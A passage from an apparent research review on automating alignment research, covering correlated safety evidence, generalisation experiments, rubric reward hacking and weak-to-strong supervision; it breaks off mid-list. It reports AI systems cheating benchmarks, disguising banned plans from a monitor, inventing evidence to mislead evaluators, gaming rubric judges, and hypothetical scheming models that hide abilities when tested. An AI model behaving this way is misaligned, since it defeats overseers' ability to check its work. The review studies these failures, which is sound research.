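Real papers will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shared assumption is true. If it is true, each paper independently comes out reassuring every time when the model is safe and half the time when it isn't. If the assumption is false, all the papers come out reassuring whatever the model is like. After ten reassuring papers, the risk is

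(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9%

A hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly lower this figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. The company would do much better to test the assumption.

That requires knowing what the assumption is. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique, but AIs with the same weights and training data may share a bias that no one has noticed, and so may their human reviewers. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. If you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, any two of the three facts are independent, yet any two together determine the third. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on models being unable to do so fails at once.

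A company could avoid much of this by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but then it has to trust whoever chose them, which may be an AI. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how strongly each claim depends on others, but these can include only the connections someone has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest making the evidence easier for people to check by having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original research shared a false assumption, a faithful condensed version would probably share it too.

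### The stronger scepticism of Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Bowkis and colleagues describe problems that more research might solve, but John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt the whole plan. Wentworth thinks research that looks good but doesn't work is more likely to lead to disaster than scheming is. In his view, people can't hand over a problem they don't understand, because they can't say what they need or recognise a good answer. He concludes that human researchers first have to understand alignment much better.

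Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve alignment, and that an AI able to solve it would be too capable to trust unless alignment had already been solved. One reply is that a very large amount of ordinary research may be enough, so developers need many AIs they can trust with ordinary research projects, rather than an AI that outdoes every human genius. That reply depends on whether alignment requires insights that human researchers wouldn't reach even with much more time, and no one has direct evidence on that.

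Carlsmith accepts that research at the level of top human experts may not be enough, however much of it is done. In that case, people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. He thinks automated research would still be useful then, because it could produce evidence that the problem is this hard, which would help persuade people not to build superintelligence.

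In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), records that they took turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superintelligence, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is supposed to help, and afterwards discussed scalable oversight in depth.

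Irving's answer is consistent with the paper he co-wrote, which treats undetected errors as open research problems. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as methods, so a successful experiment with debate or critiques wouldn't be enough to refute it.

Paul Christiano, another inventor of debate, seems to hold a view somewhere between theirs. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will find the solution while AI research is accelerating, a plan that Wentworth and Yudkowsky reject.

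### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is hard to grade, but says developers don't have to automate it first. They can start with empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate about as well as other experimental science. The AIs doing this research could run a huge number of experiments to improve grading methods, for example by studying when critiques mislead a judge or what people can learn about a model's aims from its internal activity. Developers could then use the improved methods to grade conceptual work.

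Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate how an AI produced its research as well as the research itself. Even if no one can tell whether a philosophical argument is sound, it helps to know that the AI that wrote it was careful and honest on many kinds of task that people could check. He thinks that if AIs aren't scheming, careful study of their behaviour can be extremely powerful evidence, even without much understanding of their internals. Scheming AIs would require a much higher standard of evidence, because they might deliberately behave well on the tasks that people can check.

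He is somewhat reassured that other fields have the same problem. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics also need to grade work that is hard to check, so they have commercial reasons to find good methods. He admits that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the methods could arrive too late, after AI progress has become very fast.

An experiment can show that a grading method works where someone knows the right answer. Concluding that it will also work on conceptual research still requires a conceptual judgement, so Carlsmith's reply doesn't remove the difficulty. But such experiments would give people far more evidence on which to base that judgement than they have now, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar ones.

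### AI researchers and ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of how well AI does empirical alignment research. Automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

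Five AI researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The AIs saw the scores but not the test questions. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

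The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap. The AIs tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 30%, not the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero.

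For each failure, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AIs had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost all the audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool. When the AIs had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AIs closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

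Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat. A fairer comparison is between 30 AI runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the AIs chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. The AIs in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the result shows only that they didn't need an experienced researcher to choose the starting point, not that they can do without human ideas.

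Scores for following instructions also fell as a side effect of all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

The AIs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of the 39, the AI retested the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan from the monitor. No such attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

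Another experiment came closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% in an audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

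The study is good evidence for Carlsmith's claim that AI can do useful empirical alignment research. It is much weaker evidence about hard-to-supervise tasks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose failures that already had benchmarks. Even with those benchmarks, people had to make some fuzzy judgements before the AIs began. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to decide whether it was good enough to use.

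The benchmarks and audits also rely on the assumption that behaviour in a test shows how a model will behave in real use. This assumption failed for Anthropic, which found after cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. Scientists normally correct mistakes this way, and it worked here because the damage was limited.

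### Tests that could settle the dispute

An informative experiment needs a task that the graders find hard but whose answer someone else knows. Sandwiching sets this up by using people with different expertise. For example, programmers with no training in statistics could use AI help to grade designs for medical trials, while statisticians who already know which designs have fatal flaws keep their answers hidden. The name comes from the model's position between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who check the result. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version when they gave people an unreliable chatbot.

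Sandwiching can show how much each kind of help improves the non-experts' grades and which mistakes remain. If the developer also trains a model on those grades, the experts can check whether the model learned good design or only what the non-experts liked. But sandwiching can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. Also, help that lets a novice judge like an expert may not let an expert judge a superhuman model. Carlsmith doubts that such help would enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. The experiments also have to be large and hard enough to detect problems. Irving has said that past work on scalable oversight was too underpowered to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate.

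Completed research projects can serve as tests in which even experts didn't know the answer at the start. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving a model the notes, code and meeting records of a project that finished after the model's training data ends, and comparing how well the model and human researchers continue it. A developer could train several copies of a model, each on a different gradable substitute for real research, and see which copy does best on this test. This is about as close as anyone can get to measuring whether the skill carries over. More completed projects are available for testing older models, because their training data ends earlier, but what works for them may not work for stronger models. In alignment, the published conclusion may also be wrong, so a model could pass by making the same mistake as the field.

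Passing Clymer's test by reproducing held-out discoveries made after 2020 would be strong evidence that a model can get further than its trainers had, which is the aim of truth-seeking training. But the test only includes questions that someone managed to answer, and most of those could be settled by experiment. A model could do very well on them and still be poor at questions that people can only reason about.

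Greenblatt proposes varying the quality of oversight and extrapolating from the results. A developer might train four copies of a model with graders who spend one, two, four and eight hours on each piece of work, and then have a panel spend a week reviewing each piece from all four. Suppose the panel finds serious faults in 40%, 30%, 22% and 16% of the work, respectively. The trend gives a rough idea of how many faults would remain if the panel did the grading during training, when there would be no better judge to check the work. But these figures omit faults that the panel and the graders both tend to miss. The trend could also stop holding once a model is capable enough to mislead the panel.

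Bowkis and colleagues suggest separately testing how well AIs handle correlated evidence, by having them predict groups of related events. Opinion polls in different regions, for instance, can all be wrong in the same direction, and a forecaster who treats their errors as independent will be far too confident about a national election. A model that predicts such events well can combine correlated evidence when there are many past cases to learn from, but safety assessments of new models have no comparable record.

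They also propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with AI help, looks for them. This would show which deliberate errors get past which kinds of review. But their argument is mainly about errors that an AI makes unintentionally, which may look quite different.

All of these tests could mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a graded task. A good score would still show ability, because a model can't fake a correct solution to a hard problem, but it wouldn't show that the model works as hard or reports as honestly when nobody will check. A poor score may not show a lack of ability, since a scheming model may hide what it can do. Penalties for bad behaviour don't reliably help. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to the summary of Christiano's lectures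 in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

Chen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in their experiments on larger models by rejecting any method that made a model more likely to notice a test. A developer could also disguise test tasks as ordinary work and compare the results with those from obviously graded tasks. If the model does worse on the disguised tasks, its good scores depend on knowing that someone will check. If it does equally well, it may be reliable, or it may have recognized the disguised tasks as tests, which more capable models will probably be better at doing.

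## Whether skill on graded tasks carries over to harder and different tasks

Strong supervision in other fields helps safety research only if what the model learns there carries over despite differences in difficulty, subject and whether anyone can check the answers. Researchers have mostly studied these differences separately, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others. For example, if a model trained on school physics does well on university physics, it has handled harder problems, but those problems still have answer keys.

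### From easy tasks to hard ones

The early evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation was surprisingly good. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and how hard other language models found the question. They then gave Meta's Llama-2-70b a small number of easy examples, often just ten in the prompt, and tested it on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but it starts from the model's own score without any examples:

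supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If the model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap. Across the six human measures of difficulty, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100%. The share fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

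Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college chemistry, so Hase and colleagues think the examples elicit knowledge the model already has, perhaps by prompting it to give true answers. Their results support using easy labels (which also tend to be cheaper and more accurate) to bring out an existing skill, but not to build a new one. They also note that they could only test questions people can label reliably, and that the model may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

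A model that judges answers may generalize from easier to harder problems better than one that has to produce them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and used it to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. The model that wrote the solutions was also trained only on the easier levels. It wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a system with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions got at most 46%. The reward model helped more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

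The same approach worked on programming problems. When a reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%.

The reward model, trained on easy problems, was good at picking the best of many solutions to hard problems, but using it to train the solver produced much smaller gains on those problems. In the better of two runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard ones only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of some 260. In the other run, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%.

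Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured difficulty by how more than 4,000 language models had answered each question, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers gives each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one group, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

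Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The gain shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and the model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, training on the easiest group helped on the neighbouring groups, but the benefit quickly disappeared from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Individual results are noisy in four of the six datasets, where each group had only about 75 to 130 questions. The pattern was still broadly the same across models.

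### Why the findings on difficulty differ

Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated generalisation, partly because they mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty. What people find hard turned out to be only weakly related to what models find hard. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were, if anything, slightly easier for models. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make the gap between "easy" training questions and "hard" test questions smaller than it looks. Earlier studies also divided questions into only two or three groups, which hides how well models generalise across large gaps in difficulty.

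The studies also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training. If training on hard examples adds only two points and training on easy ones adds one and a half, the easy examples recover 75% of the gain, even though neither helped much. Training also probably had less left to elicit from Kordi and colleagues' models, which had already been instruction-tuned, than from Llama-2-70b, which had only been pretrained. Both findings can be true. Kordi and colleagues didn't test reward models, so their results don't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding about judges either.

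A developer who wants to train on tasks that experts can grade chooses them by what people find manageable, but whether the skill carries over seems to depend on how difficult the tasks are for the model. A target task that looks only slightly harder to an expert may be much harder for the model, or no harder at all. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, training on easy puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones, which shows that the gap in difficulty can be too large even within one game.

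### From one field to another

Joshua Clymer studied how far judgement carries over between fields before he proposed truth-seeking training. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) hoped that a reward model trained on requests people can judge, such as one for a healthy grocery list, would also judge a request to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research". They couldn't test that directly, so they built 69 pairs of datasets with known answers. For each pair, they trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other. The model had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

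Transfer between very different subjects was often good. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only to judge Python programs, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. This was 87% of the accuracy it reached when trained on history.

Other pairs tested whether the model had learned to judge instruction following or something that usually goes with it. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to write in all capitals, but it also mentions that anyone who did would get $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that broke the instruction. They also tended to favour answers that repeated common human misconceptions, and to favour accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

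The trained reward models often preferred the response to which the original language model gave a higher probability as text, which is a clue to what they had learned. Across the test datasets, they chose the more probable response 70% of the time and the correct response only 66% of the time. Larger models transferred better between ordinary subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose such mistakes. Clymer and colleagues put 15 of the hardest pairs of training and test datasets into a benchmark, and even the best of seven training methods scored close to chance or below it on six of them.

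The good result on US history is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model that gives higher scores to text resembling what people normally write will do well in most subjects, because good answers usually resemble it too. In safety research, such a model might give higher scores to experiment designs that resemble published ones, even when they repeat the same mistakes. The experiment used 2023 models, and newer ones may do better, but it shows why a developer can't infer from good scores in several fields that a judge has learned the intended standard.

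For models that produce answers, how well skill carries over depends heavily on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over more consistently than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

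Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and trained another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Both copies used the same mathematics problems and nothing else.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
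|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The copy trained by imitation and the copy trained by reinforcement learning were almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged some other skills. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly changed words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so". It works with answers the model wrote itself, so it can reward better reasoning without changing much else.

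This suggests that developers who want skills to transfer should have experts grade a model's own attempts rather than write example answers for it to copy. But the table probably overstates how much reasoning improved. A model that gets only 10% of simple reading questions right probably often fails to answer in the expected form, and any training that fixes this will raise its score, even if its reasoning stays the same. Every test in the table also has an answer key, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to tasks without one.

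### From tasks with an answer key to tasks without one

Dario Amodei gave no figures for his claim that training on checkable tasks already carries over to uncheckable ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest public measurement of this effect. They trained small models with the same reinforcement learning method and number of prompts each time, varying only the source of the prompts (mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests) and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program or model that compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

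They measured conversational quality with AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, won 4.3% of the comparisons before training, 29.9% after training on mathematics with an answer key, and 61.2% after training on chat with the reward model. Training on mathematics so gave about 45% of the improvement that training on chat gave. On Arena-Hard, a second test of conversation, it gave about 71%.

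So part of the improvement carried over, as Amodei expects, but a wider range of checkable questions added little. Training on many academic subjects with an answer key raised the AlpacaEval score only to 35.1%, and General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many such questions, reached 30.3%. When Yin and colleagues kept the academic questions but replaced the answer key with the reward model, the score rose to 47.8%. An answer key doesn't reward clarity or a sensible choice of what to include, so training with one puts little pressure on the model to improve at either.

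Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was almost complete. The model trained only on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference reward model may already reward correct reasoning to some extent. This is a reason to train on open-ended tasks when a decent judge is available.

That condition is easier to meet for chat than for safety research, because people can usually tell whether a chat reply is helpful. The test also used an AI judge, which may share some of the reward model's preferences. The gap between the two kinds of training remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting. However, the models were small, and the experiment included no research tasks and no projects longer than a single reply.

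*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without a reliable check on their writing tend to produce fluent text of low quality, and it proposes learning a reward that recognises expert writing. For research reports, such a reward would also have to distinguish well-founded conclusions from ones that only sound like an expert's.

### Whether rubrics can replace an answer key

Another way to make open-ended work gradable is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In the version *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A rubric for the design of an honesty test might give 3 points for a control condition, 2 for hiding from the model that it is being tested, and 1 for a clear rule for counting lies. A design with only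 the control condition and the counting rule would score 4/6, or 0.67.

Rubric-based training can fail because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' marks. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the credit for newly satisfied criteria, according to the training judge, all three panel models rejected.

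During training with the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, the judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the model learned to write. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

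The strong judge did much better. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of its new credit in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer had only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, a judge might accept "we take care not to alert the model" as a way of hiding the test. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a similar mistake, in which a judge rewards empty assurances when the required content is missing.

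Training with the strong judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded including content, which encouraged longer answers with more claims and so more chances to be wrong.

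They also found a way to tell when training with a weak judge stops helping, without consulting the panel. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely and peaked within 100 training steps of it. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it seems to show only whether the model has learned the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal gaps in the rubric itself.

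Researchers have proposed several remedies this year. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality get worse as the total score rises, because the model concentrates on aspects that many criteria cover. They compare answers on each aspect separately and use overall preferences between answers to infer aspects that the rubric misses. They report better answers in chat, science and medicine.

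Inferring missing aspects seems the most useful of these for safety research because it could catch requirements that nobody wrote down, though not ones that never occurred to the graders.

### Tests on safety research itself

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on a safety research task, which was to write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an alignment project. They trained on about 300 real project proposals from two research training programmes and tested on another 60. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on its scores raised the quality of the plans by 18 points, as judged by Opus itself, and Ye and Benton treated this gain as the most that training could achieve.

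When Haiku 4.5 graded the plans instead, training recovered 39% of that improvement if the researchers stopped training before Opus's scores began to fall. Giving the Haiku grader rubrics based on Opus's reviews recovered about 35%, so the rubrics didn't help. Fine-tuning the grader on Opus's full written reviews recovered all of the improvement. This result is encouraging for developers who have a good expert, but it can't show whether the plans were good by any standard other than Opus's.

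The study also trained the model on the target task, so it doesn't test transfer from other fields. No published study appears to have trained a model on accurately graded work in another field and then measured whether its safety research improved. None of the experiments above measured whether a model works as carefully when it expects no one to check.

When a model learns to forecast the results of existing honesty tests and then has to design new ones, the largest change is that the new task has no answer key. The subject stays the same, but designing tests may also be harder for the model, and nobody knows by how much. Given the results on conversation, it is reasonable to expect that training on forecasts will improve the designs somewhat, though probably less than good direct feedback would. That expectation extrapolates from small models and short replies to work that even experts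 can't judge reliably.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the forecaster might be more useful for judging test designs than for producing them. A good honesty test gives different results for an honest model and a deceptive one, so a developer could have the forecaster predict both results and reject any design for which the two predictions are the same. This would catch some bad designs without human grading, but only if the forecasts stayed accurate for new kinds of test and for models that deceive more skilfully than any in the training data.

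## Whether a strong model corrects its supervisor's errors or copies them

A developer who trains a model directly on safety research doesn't need skills to transfer from other fields, but some of the labels will be wrong. The training is worth doing only if the stronger model corrects many of those mistakes. That depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose graders label 1,000 designs for honesty tests as sound or unsound and get 200 of them wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, about four in five labels are right within any group of similar designs. A student model that in effect takes a majority vote within each group will be wrong about 6% of the time with five labels per group, and about 0.04% of the time with 25. No rule that applies to new designs can match more than about 800 of the labels, because nothing about a design indicates whether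 its label is wrong. The student therefore does best by learning what makes a design sound.

Now suppose the graders make the same mistake on 200 designs. Each design's only flaw is a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. The graders never notice, so they mark all 200 as sound. More labels no longer help, because every similar design gets the same wrong label. A student that has learned what makes a design sound still matches only 800 of the 1,000 labels, but one that has learned what graders approve matches them all.

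Training makes the graders' labels as probable as possible, so it favours a student that copies the graders. Suppose the graders mislabel 20% of designs. A student that knows which designs are sound, and gives the correct answer 80% probability each time, has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50, whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern. No student can do better on new designs if the mistakes are random, but if they follow a pattern, a student that copies the graders can bring its loss close to zero.

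Many real mistakes lie between these extremes. Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background and mislabel a cow standing on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this kind of mistake mathematically for simple linear models. They compared the share of unusual examples in the data the teacher learned from with the share in the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal and there are enough labels, the student always beats the teacher. The gain tends to shrink as the difference between the shares grows, and the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels.

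The experiments on standard image sets agreed with the theory. Retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about helped when the shares differed a lot. Graders of AI research may well face unequal shares, because they learned to judge from human research, and AI research probably has a different mix of flaws. Retraining on confident examples would help only if the student hadn't also become confident about the graders' mistakes.

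### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain what a student may learn instead of the truth. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but the model must represent the tampering somewhere in order to predict the video.

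The developer therefore trains an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the right answers for scenes simple enough for them to understand. This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" states in human terms what the model has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers unless the video misleads people, which is when the developer most needs a true answer.

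If people label every training scene correctly, the translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well. If people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it predicts those mistakes. Random mistakes don't give it this advantage, since it can't predict them any better than the translator can.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside because they were already worried that training might produce a simulator even from perfect labels. That concern also applies to strong supervision, which relies on perfect labels for questions people can answer. But they look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so they don't estimate how often it would fail. The translator might be easier to learn, since it uses what the model has already worked out, but a model pretrained on human writing already has much of what it needs to simulate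 people.

### Measuring how often training fools people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model. They trained one model of 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained its reward model on people's judgements of such arguments in one run and on general chat preferences in another. Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program.

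| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

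The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. According to their comments, the model quoted selectively, invented evidence and made consistent but false arguments. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators look for. Its programs could be partly wrong and still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

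The programming evaluators were quite predictable. They usually checked a program with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether the program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, but only 0.49 with whether it was correct. A model could therefore predict the verdicts better from those two tests than from whether the program was correct.

Two evaluators' verdicts on a program also correlated at 0.63. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. This is fairly direct evidence that human graders' errors can be systematic, even when the graders have relevant training and are paid more for correct verdicts.

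Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. The programming result depends partly on that choice of reward, though people gave the verdicts in the table. The models were also small, and graders with more time or AI help would probably catch more errors. But a safety researcher reviewing many AI-written papers may not have much more time for each claim than those graders had.

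The study also tested whether a probe of the model's internal activity could detect the misleading outputs. The probe identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance), but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. A detector that catches planted errors may therefore miss unplanned ones.

### AI agents in search of better methods

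Anthropic's April 2026 study is much more encouraging about what a student can do with weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

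Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as using the model's internal activity or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result.

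Five of the agents' methods show how a student can improve on its labels:

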